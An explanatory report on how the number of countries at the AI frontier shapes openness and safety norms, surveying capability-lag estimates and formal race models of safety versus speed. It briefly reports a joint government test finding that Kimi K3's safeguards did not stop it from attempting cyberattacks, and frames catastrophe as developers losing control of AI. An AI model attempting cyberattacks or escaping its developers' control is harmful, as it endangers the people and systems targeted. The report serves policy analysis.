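# How the number of countries developing AI affects openness and safety norms

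## How many countries develop frontier AI, and what could their number change?

Several countries want to build the most capable AI systems, but very few can. The number that can may affect how openly and carefully they work, even if the systems and their dangers stay the same. If only one country could build them, its developers could publish their methods or keep them secret, and test for a year or release a system immediately, without any foreign competitor gaining from the choice. If two rival countries could, one might pull ahead while the other spent a month on testing. If six could, some of them allies, a rule about testing would have to suit all six.

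Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines general-purpose systems as those that can do a wide variety of tasks, from writing text to generating code. A national actor is a state together with the AI developers under its jurisdiction. The United States is therefore one national actor, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI compete with one another there. It would hold a monopoly if no other country could build frontier AI, even if several US firms could. A safety norm is a shared expectation about precautions, such as testing before release, whether or not they are required by law.

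Openness covers four practices: publishing research, releasing model weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone run a copy), disclosing capabilities and incidents, and allowing outside inspection. A developer can do more of one while doing less of another.

The technical report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published on its V4 Pro model made the model look more capable than US government tests did. In the report, V4 Pro roughly matched American models that were two months old, but the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found it was eight months behind. Models with openly released weights can also receive less official scrutiny. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic has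 disclosed how many exchanges Chinese firms had with its models in order to learn from them, and it now hides the models' full reasoning from users, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Governments can also test models whose weights are closed. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared a Chinese model with American ones that nobody outside the American firms can download, and the American models' safeguards were switched off for the test.

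### One country, two, or more

In late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, with 65 points. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta also ranked ahead of the Chinese developers. The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Xiaomi and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). France also has a developer, Mistral.

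The number of countries developing frontier AI depends on how the frontier is defined. If a country must have produced a model that set the capability record, there is one. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). At the end of 2025, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Even this count depends partly on how developers are assigned to countries. The table behind the finding lists Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, under both the United States and the United Kingdom, while Epoch AI's May 2026 table lists it under the United States alone. A count based on these tables would therefore drop the United Kingdom solely because the developer's country label changed.

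Under a looser definition of the frontier, such as being within a year of the record, China usually counts. In Epoch AI's data, Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, but the gap ranged from four months to fourteen, so China would not have counted when the gap was widest. If notable models of any rank count, the total is more clearly two countries. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index for 2026 lists 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones.

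France would count only if the threshold were lowered again. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch's scale, while OpenAI's o3 had reached about 147 the month before. This comparison is old and a poor guide to Mistral's standing at the end of 2026, but it gives a rough sense of the gap. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, argues that the field could become multipolar, and points to the growing market for AI with both civil and military uses in the European Union, Israel, South Korea, the UK and Ukraine. It expects smaller countries to do better in the races to spread AI through the economy and to find applications for it than in the race to the frontier. It calls its conclusions speculative.

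Some countries have no frontier developer, so they are not national actors at the frontier, but they may still have a say over the countries that are. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Data centres elsewhere in Asia rented computing power to Chinese firms until the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on the practice. The UK runs the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests both American and Chinese models.

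### How far behind is second place?

Most people who measure the gap between first and second place do so in months, by finding when a leading model first reached the trailing model's score. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) notes that this leaves out how far the leader has advanced since then. In June 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a GPT-5.4 model that was 3.4 months older, but by then Claude Fable 5 stood at 60.

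The lag of Chinese models behind American ones is also easily confused with the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones. The two overlap because most Chinese developers release their best models for download, as 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* notes. The overlap is only partial, since Alibaba offers Qwen3-Max only through its own interface and OpenAI has released the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

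Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The previous October, Epoch had put the gap at three months, or about seven points. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated a lag of four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier; in a simulated attack on a corporate network, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was a little under seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It warns that its tests cover only cyber capabilities and can't be used to draw conclusions about others. It also could not tell whether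 open models would soon reproduce the jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released that July, had not reproduced it. In the joint British and American test, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the same network attack, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, which the American models managed in about 20 cases. By October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model was six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Open models were also about seven months behind in reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. These gaps are larger than those AISI and Epoch reported earlier in the year, but they come from different tests, so they are weak evidence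 of a widening trend.

The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro came from benchmarks fixed in advance, some of them never published. On a well-known set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek scored 90% and GPT-5.5 96%. On an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 78%. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a similar pattern, with public benchmarks understating the lag by almost a factor of two. It suggests caution because people who run private tests often use third-party hosts to protect their data, and a badly configured host can make an open model look worse than it is.

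Other sources report a smaller gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it in October at around 3%, the lowest on record, and Caixin Global reported a Stanford figure of 2.7%. *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Bloomberg Businessweek piece published in Spanish by El Financiero, described Kimi K3 as practically level with Anthropic's best model at a fraction of the cost. Its own trial asked seven models to build an online coffee shop, and most produced a fully working site. The job cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Claude Fable 5.

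Much of this disagreement is about units. An eight-point gap on the ECI sounds like parity because it is only 5 percent of the leader's score of about 159, but Epoch also estimates it as four months. A task that nearly every model completes is useful for comparing prices but not much help in judging who is ahead. Six to nine months seems the safest estimate of China's lag at the end of 2026. ChinaTalk put the lag in December at six to seven months and suggested adding about two more, because American firms often keep their strongest models in-house for months before release. Tom's Hardware reported an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months as chips and access to American models became harder to get.

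### What the number could change

Number could matter in at least five ways, and they need not push in the same direction.

The most familiar effect is the pressure to be first. A country alone at the frontier can slow down without being overtaken. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, argued that with a lead of six to nine months, "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours. It is less obvious whether a third or a sixth competitor adds to the pressure, and researchers build formal race models largely to answer that question.

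The arrival of a second country could make a field more secretive or more open, depending on what that country already knows. If it lacks a technique and could use it, the leader has a reason to keep the technique secret. But once the second country has found the technique for itself, the leader has little left to protect, and publishing may bring users or prestige with little downside.

A third channel is copying. Chinese firms can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), wait for American firms to prove that a method works, and buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose estimate ChinaTalk uses, puts the computing power of the top American developers at about 16 times that of the Chinese ones, which by past trends should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation removes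 about half of that lead. If so, slower American progress would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, and China's place in the count depends partly on American progress. The size of the effect is disputed. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, but *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts told Fortune this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress; they have also learnt to do more with less computing power.

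Agreements can get harder to reach as more countries develop frontier AI, because each pair of countries may have its own disputes and doubts about cheating. A country that alone develops frontier AI can set rules at home and needs no treaty. Two countries form one pair, six form fifteen, and *n* countries form *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Counting pairs overstates the difficulty where small states follow large ones.

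Finally, a second country can supply outside criticism, because it has people who understand the technology and a motive to look for faults in a rival's version. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. CAISI's joint test with AISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A rival's motive to find faults is also a reason to check its findings. Britain's part in the joint test suggests that a critic needs expertise and access more than a frontier model of its own.

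### What else varies along with number

A rise in secrecy in the years after a second country reached the frontier would not be enough to show that the number of countries caused it, because other things tend to change at the same time.

The effect of the number of countries also depends on the gap between them. If one country is ten years ahead of another, it may act much as if it had no rival, but if the two are a month apart, both may be afraid to pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can go in pacing, which means deliberately developing more slowly than they could so that safety work keeps up. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that the measured lead is the deciding factor. Benchmarks kept showing China months behind, yet people in Washington kept saying that it was catching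 up, and nobody she asked there could say how large a lead would be enough. In her account, perceived threat explains much of what others attribute to the gap.

That threat depends on enmity, meaning how bad each side thinks it would be if the other won. If Canada were the second country at the frontier, the count would still be two, but the United States would probably worry less. The only country close behind the United States is also authoritarian, so the present case doesn't show how much of the effect comes from having a second country and how much comes from which country it is.

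Of the four, competition between firms is the easiest to mistake for competition between countries. Epoch AI's list of record-setting models shows that in the spring of 2025 Google DeepMind took the ECI record from OpenAI, which regained it sixteen days later. Any hurry this caused did not require a second country. Firms and their governments can also want different things. By October 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all backed some kind of slowdown, El Financiero reported, while neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed willing to go along.

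## Do more rivals mean less safety?

In most formal models of a technology race, adding a competitor makes a disaster more likely. The size of the increase depends on assumptions that nobody can yet check, and under some of them an extra competitor lowers the risk. Most of the models describe firms, or teams of no particular nationality, so applying them to countries requires a further argument.

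Several of them build on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum *µ*. Each also chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

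A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Bova, Müller and Harack note in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) that a disaster is equally bad for every team, whichever team caused it.

The maximum *µ* determines how much recklessness can help a team. Dropping every precaution adds one point to the team's score, while a difference in capability can be worth up to *µ* points. Against a fully careful rival, a reckless team can therefore make up any capability deficit when *µ* = 1, but only a deficit of up to one point out of a possible four when *µ* = 4.

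### Why an extra team adds risk

Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. They thought this was close to the position of AI developers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which approach would work.

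Since all the teams know equally little, they all choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now suppose one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*. Its score goes up by *ε*, which raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, a difference of *es*, so the expected gain from cutting the corner is *εes*/*µ*. The cost is that its AI is now *ε* more likely to cause a disaster. This matters only if the team was going to win anyway, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain no longer exceeds the cost:

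*es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, and therefore *s* = *µ*/(*en*)

This holds as long as *µ* is below *en*. Once *µ* reaches *en*, no team gains by cutting corners, so all of them take full precautions. With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose *s* = 1/2, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses *s* = 1/5, and the risk rises to 80%. The increase can also be abrupt. At *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take full precautions, but adding a third raises the risk from zero to 33%.

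The number of teams affects this calculation only by changing the risk a team takes when it cuts corners. An extra rival makes each team less likely to win, and only the winner's carelessness can cause a disaster, so every team has less reason to be careful, including the eventual winner. The extra rival doesn't raise the chance that cutting a corner wins the race, because there are more teams to overtake but each is less likely to be in front.

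### When an extra team helps

Adding teams also raises the risk in the version where everybody knows everybody's capability. The exception is the version in between, where each team knows its own capability and nobody else's. A team with capability *x* then chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), or full safety if its capability is at least as large as the denominator. Strong teams can afford precautions because they will probably win anyway. The most capable team always wins, and the risk of disaster is

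1 − *µn*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] if *µ* is below *en* − *e* + 1, and

(*en* − *e* + 1)^*n*/[(*n* + 1)*µ*^*n*] otherwise.

The table applies these formulas with enmity at 0.5.

| Number of teams | Risk of disaster at *µ* = 1 | Risk of disaster at *µ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55.6% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 62.5% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 68.0% | 3.1% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 4.0% |
| 6 | 75.5% | 6.4% |

When recklessness can decide the race, at *µ* = 1, every added team reduces safety. At *µ* = 4, five teams are slightly safer than two. The curves for two and five teams cross at about *µ* = 3.8.

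Armstrong and colleagues explain that only weak teams take risks in this version, and that with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. At *µ* = 4, the chance that both of two teams have a capability below 1.5 is 14%, while the chance that all of five do is under 1%. However, adding teams also raises the capability below which a team skimps on safety, from 1.5 with two teams to 3 with five. The winner of a five-team race therefore skimps more often (24% of the time, against 14% with two teams), but when it does, the average risk is only half as large (17% against 33%), so the overall risk is slightly lower.

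The improvement doesn't last, either. At *µ* = 4 the risk is lowest with three or four teams and reaches 34% with ten. The improvement also depends on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues say that deliberately splitting up teams would help only in very specific situations, and that someone would have to ensure the new teams did not remember each other's capabilities. The United States and China are far from that level of secrecy, because they publish test results and the US government tests Chinese models itself. The exception shows that adding teams doesn't always raise the risk, but it is a poor reason to want more countries at the frontier.

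*To regulate or not* (2019) reaches the usual result that more rivals mean less safety, but for a different reason. In its model, some teams always develop safely and others never do, regardless of the competition. A team that skips precautions can develop faster than the rest, and a larger group is more likely to include at least one such team, which then wins. If each team had a one in ten chance of being reckless, for example, there would be at least one reckless team in 19% of pairs and 41% of groups of five.

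### Labs racing for a commercial prize

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, models how fast labs choose to develop AI during a takeoff period. The period begins with an AI able to automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but going more slowly gives safety research time to accumulate. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

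A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by more than a certain amount, which Gan calls its hurdle. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is just *r*, the monthly discount rate. For *N* racing labs it is

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value and *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds. The first term grows with *N* because a lab takes account of only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second grows because there are more rivals to take the prize from. In Gan's baseline, a head start of one year multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5.

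| | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two racing labs | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four racing labs | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Five racing labs behave exactly as four do, because four already use as much of their computing power for research as they can. That limit is 95%, since each lab uses a fixed 5% for safety. In the table, most of the harm from adding rivals comes in going from two labs to three.

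The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the 75% probability of catastrophe and the figure of three labs. Gan then chose *κ* so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on research. The model itself produces the 69 months and the figures for other numbers of labs, and Gan presents all of it as an illustration. The 69 months also assumes a rule so strict that labs almost stop doing capability research. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47%.

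The contrast shrinks if AI is less dangerous. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, labs under the common rule would spend 0.72% of their computing power on research. By Gan's formula for arrival dates, the takeoff would then last about 48 months. If the probability were below about 12%, no value of *κ* would make three labs choose the assumed speed. The median AI researcher in surveys Gan cites put the risk lower than that, at 5 to 10%. But those surveys did not ask about a takeoff at full speed, and Gan argues that the risk from such a takeoff should be higher than general estimates.

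The assumption about how danger is divided among labs matters more for the effect of adding rivals. Gan divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, so a fourth lab adds competitive pressure but doesn't increase that amount. In a variant where each lab adds its own danger, the pressure from the prize peaks at three labs, and further entrants can make each lab race less hard. Total risk still rises with each additional lab from one to five. Gan calculated this for those cases and doesn't claim it as a general rule.

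Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, instead hold the industry's total resources fixed and have each firm divide its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the same resources, more of the total goes into speed, and the risk of disaster if somebody succeeds rises. They also find that each firm expects to gain from achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at or above the human level) only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, each firm expects to lose by achieving AGI but races anyway. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

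The effect of resources such as chips also depends on whether the number of firms is above the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race. When there are few firms, it can still lower the risk of disaster, because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety. Above the critical number, it raises the risk. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry of two or three firms and reduce it in a crowded one.

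The two models suit different events. If an American lab split in two, the new labs would divide its existing chips and engineers, as in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. When a second country starts developing AI, it adds its own engineers and data centres, which is closer to Gan's model. Even then, the two countries' supplies overlap where both need chips from Taiwan.

### If every lab published everything

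In Gan's model, if every lab publishes its capability findings immediately, they all work from one shared frontier. No lab can get ahead, so there is no contest for the prize. Each lab's research also moves everyone forward and adds to a danger they all share, so a lab that speeds up weighs all of that danger against its own reward for arriving sooner. Both reasons for racing disappear, and total research falls to the level of the common rule. Ending the contest while findings stayed private would achieve most of this reduction, with labs using 0.33% of their computing power for research, compared with 0.06% under immediate publication.

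Gan lists three ways real publication falls short of this. Labs publish late, they keep some research private, and what they do publish also reaches foreign rivals. At Gan's own value for *κ*, publishing six months late would give a lab a head start that raised its odds against each rival by more than half.

The result concerns published methods, not open weights, because a developer can release weights without revealing how it produced them. Gan's model also leaves out the risk that someone outside the race uses a published method to do harm, since the catastrophe it considers is developers losing control of their AI. For the result to apply to two countries, both would have to publish at once. If only one did, the other could use its findings without sharing its own, and the publisher would give away the lead that its government probably wanted to protect.

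### Competition that pays for safety

In the models so far, precautions slow developers down and a disaster hurts everyone. In many accidents, though, most of the damage falls on whoever caused them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI developer that sells access to its system to several competing businesses. If a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, for example, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers. Safety training makes such accidents rarer, which lowers the agency's costs and lets it take business from its competitors.

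The competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. Part of what each firm gains from being safer is taken from its rivals, and a coordinated industry would have no reason to invest for that gain. As the number of firms grows, each invests less because competition reduces its profits, but the developer that supplies them invests more because its safety work benefits all the firms it supplies. Total investment falls as firms are added when there are few of them and rises when there are many.

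Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and models competition between businesses that use an AI system, not between those building the most capable one, so the result doesn't contradict Gan's. Tsoy's result suggests that rivalry encourages precautions when a careless competitor bears the cost of its own accidents and customers can switch to a safer one. Countries might compete this way to sell reliable AI systems abroad. This pressure seems less likely to affect a secret military project, which has no customers.

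Two competitors can also be too slow to release AI systems. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study two firms deciding whether to release a system now or test it first. The first to release gets a larger share of the market but also lets the other learn whether the technology is safe. When the advantage of going first is strong, both may release too early. When testing is imprecise and the two technologies are similar, each may prefer to let the other take the risk, and they release fewer systems than would maximise their joint profit.

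These results all describe what calculating players would do. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI models play a race game in groups of two to five. In each round, a player could take a safe step or an unsafe one that was 50% longer but raised its risk of losing everything if it finished first. Unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size, and the patterns differed between models. This is weak evidence against the theory, because some models that could recite the rules still lost track of the game or miscalculated the payoffs, and Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory.

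### From labs to countries

Findings about firms are often applied to states with little argument. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, analyses two profit-seeking firms and says in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They might, but a country can't simply be treated as another lab.

The United States alone has at least five competing developers. In Gan's model, four labs already race as fast as they can, so a foreign rival could not make them go any faster, but it could leave nobody able to slow them down. A government could in principle impose a common rule on every lab under its jurisdiction, but no higher authority can impose one on two governments. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues consider consolidation and limits on resources,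 but no competition authority can impose mergers or resource limits on two states either. If this is right, the step from one country to two matters more than the step from two to three, because it puts a common rule out of a single government's reach.

A government could still slow its own labs and hope that the other followed. In Gan's three-lab case this achieves little. If one lab drops to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A rule binding all three would have brought it down to 6%. (The White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race at all in this model, because it sets no limit on speed.)

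Two competitors may be a more hopeful case than three. Gan works out how evenly matched labs respond when one of them slows slightly. With *N* labs, the others also slow if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Below that threshold, they speed up. The threshold is zero with two labs, so when one slows, the other always slows somewhat too. It rises to three with three labs, eight with four, and fifteen with five. This is encouraging for two rival states, but the result applies to a small change from a tie, and China is several months behind the United States.

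That inequality is a problem for the 2013 model too. Its teams draw their capabilities from the same range, whereas the top American developers have far more computing power than the Chinese ones. A sixth country with a small national project would raise *n* by one but pose little threat, so the formula would overstate the harm the country did.

States may also value the outcomes differently than firms do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race or pause. It leaves out other countries because so few have the computing power and talent to compete. In the model, a state can consider losing control of AI to be worse than winning would be good. If it fears losing control enough, pausing is in its own interest.

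In the 2013 model, the same idea corresponds to low enmity. Suppose a state values winning at 1, losing at 0 and a disaster at −4. On a scale where a disaster is worth 0 and winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0.8, so enmity (*e*) is only 0.2. With *µ* at 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, two such states would take every precaution, and so would five, so the number of countries would hardly matter if all of them feared a disaster that much.

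*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) supports the opposite view. It also models a two-player race, but the harm from a catastrophe falls on every player alike, so it cancels out when a player compares its options. Adding more players does not change this. The disagreement seems to be about whether a state believes its own restraint would make the disaster less likely. A state that thinks a rival will build the dangerous system regardless has no reason to hold back, even if the shared harm would be enormous. Dziuda attributes much the same reasoning to firms.

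All these models are least informative about a country with no rival. In the 2013 model, teams skimp on safety only to beat someone, so a team on its own would take every precaution and never have a disaster. This follows from the assumptions and is not evidence about monopolies, and the formulas themselves need at least two teams. In Gan's model, setting *N* to 1 in the hurdle leaves only the discount rate, so a lone lab would behave like labs under the common rule and still face a 6% probability of catastrophe. Even without rivals, that lab considers only its own stake, not what everyone else would lose.

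In Choi and colleagues' model, a lone firm releases its system at the right time for society only if the share of the harm to others that it pays for in damages equals its profit as a share of the benefit to consumers. If it pays for a tenth of the harm and receives half of the benefit, it will tend to release too early, even without competitors. A government might take more of the harm into account than a firm would, but it might also pay less for its mistakes, since it sets its own liability.

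A lone developer can also cause a disaster by mistake because real developers, unlike teams in the 2013 model, don't know exactly how safe they are. A rival with the expertise to find faults might therefore reduce the overall risk, despite adding competitive pressure. Suppose a developer working alone had a 10% chance of causing a disaster by mistake, and criticism from two rivals would halve it. In the race with *µ* at 4, where competition among three teams creates a risk of about 3%, the total would be about 8%, so the rivals would make the world slightly safer. With *µ* at 1, competition among three teams creates a risk of over 60%, which is far more than criticism could remove.

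## How do closeness, hostility and knowledge of rivals change the risk?

In models with two competitors, the risk of disaster ranges from zero to about 90%, depending on how close the rivals are, how hostile they are (how much each fears the other's success), and what each knows about the other. Hostility generally raises the risk, while closeness and knowledge can raise or lower it.

### Laggards that gamble

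A state that is behind may take risks that it wouldn't take if it were level with its rival. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study when states deploy a powerful technology before learning how to make it safe. In their model, two states gain technical knowledge over time, and the one behind may catch up. Each can deploy now or wait until it understands the technology better. Deploying early may win a lasting advantage, but it risks a disaster that would hurt both.

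If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard holds back unless it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous than an uneven one, because two states could deploy early instead of one. If hostility is high and the laggard is closer to the leader in capability, it is willing to gamble while still behind. Catching up then lowers the shared risk, because the laggard no longer needs to gamble to have a chance.

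A simplified calculation shows why hostility and capability both matter. Suppose the laggard expects the leader to win safely if it waits. If it deploys immediately, it has a chance *w* of winning and a chance *d* of causing a disaster, and otherwise the leader still wins. With the payoffs of the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues (1 for winning, 1 − *e* for losing and 0 for a disaster), deploying is better than waiting when

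*ew* > *d*(1 − *e*)

If the chance of disaster is 20% and enmity is 0.9, the laggard will gamble when its chance of winning by doing so is above about 2%. If enmity is 0.3, that chance must be above 47%. A state so far behind that its chance is only 1% will wait in either case. A state level with its rival, with even odds of winning safely if it waits, would need a 52% chance to gamble, even with enmity at 0.9.

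The most dangerous position for a bitter rival is therefore somewhere in the middle, close enough to have a chance but too far behind to win carefully. It is hard to tell whether China, at six to nine months behind, is in that position, because the theory doesn't translate into months. But it does suggest that widening the gap is not always safer. Pushing a level rival slightly behind could make it more reckless, while pushing it a long way behind could make it give up. (A leader might also share knowledge in return for the laggard's restraint, a bargain that *The IAEA Solution* analyses.)

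*Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when states are not already deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer reduces the overall risk by less than expected, or even increases it. This effect is known as risk compensation. For example, a state might be willing to deploy the bold version of a system only if the chance of disaster is 20% or less. At 30%, it chooses a cautious version with a 5% chance. If researchers then halve the bold version's risk to 15%, the state switches to it, and the risk everyone faces triples. The research makes the world safer than before only once it brings the bold version's risk below 5%. But if a state would have deployed the bold version anyway, every improvement makes that state safer.

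### How much a small lead is worth

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep that model's capabilities, safety choices and payoffs but let luck affect the result. They consider two states. Each has a performance *k*, which is its capability minus its level of safety, and the first state wins with probability

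1 / [1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))]

This is a logistic contest function, in which *m* measures how decisive the race is. When *m* is 0, all competitors are equally likely to win. As *m* grows, the result depends more on performance, until the 2013 rule applies.

If two states are exactly equal and know it, the effect of decisiveness on safety can be calculated as for two equally ignorant teams in the 2013 model, except that lowering safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises the chance of winning by *εm*/4 instead of *ε*/*µ*. The states therefore reduce their safety *s* to 2/(*em*), or take every precaution if that figure is above 1. With enmity at 0.9, the results are as follows.

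| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.1 | Safety chosen by two equal states | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 57% | 0.74 | 26% |
| 6 | 65% | 0.37 | 63% |
| 20 | 88% | 0.11 | 89% |

Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that when states don't know each other's capabilities, greater decisiveness always increases risk, except where the risk is zero. When states do know them, the proof covers only the two extremes. In simulations, the risk rises steeply and then falls slightly once *m* passes 20.

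Decisiveness is probably low when a field is young. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer an extra year of work would bring them to building one. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb. Decisiveness is hard to quantify, and a developer's confidence about future progress is only a rough guide to it. If AI companies exaggerate how predictable progress is, they may make their governments more willing to cut corners on safety.

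### Knowing where the rival stands

Armstrong and colleagues found in 2013 that information usually makes a race more dangerous. In one version of their model, the teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own. If there are two teams, the laggard will lower its safety to overtake, but only down to (1 − *e*) times the leader's level, where *e* is the enmity between them. Below that, it would rather lose to a careful leader than win with an AI likely to cause a disaster. The leader can work this out, so it chooses the highest level of safety that still keeps it in front. That level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability, or full safety if Δ is at least *e*. With enmity at 0.9, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes every precaution, one that is 0.45 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is 0.09 ahead chooses only 0.1.

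The table gives the risk for two teams under the 2013 rule. As before, *µ* is the maximum capability. When *µ* is low, a team can win by being more reckless than its rival.

| Enmity | *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |

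When a team learns its own capability, the danger rises because a weak team discovers that it needs to take risks. Learning the rival's capability as well adds to the danger at *µ* = 4, where a team that discovers it has a close rival drops precautions it would otherwise have kept. But it makes no difference in one of the other two cases and lowers the risk in the other, so secrecy isn't always safer, even in the 2013 model.

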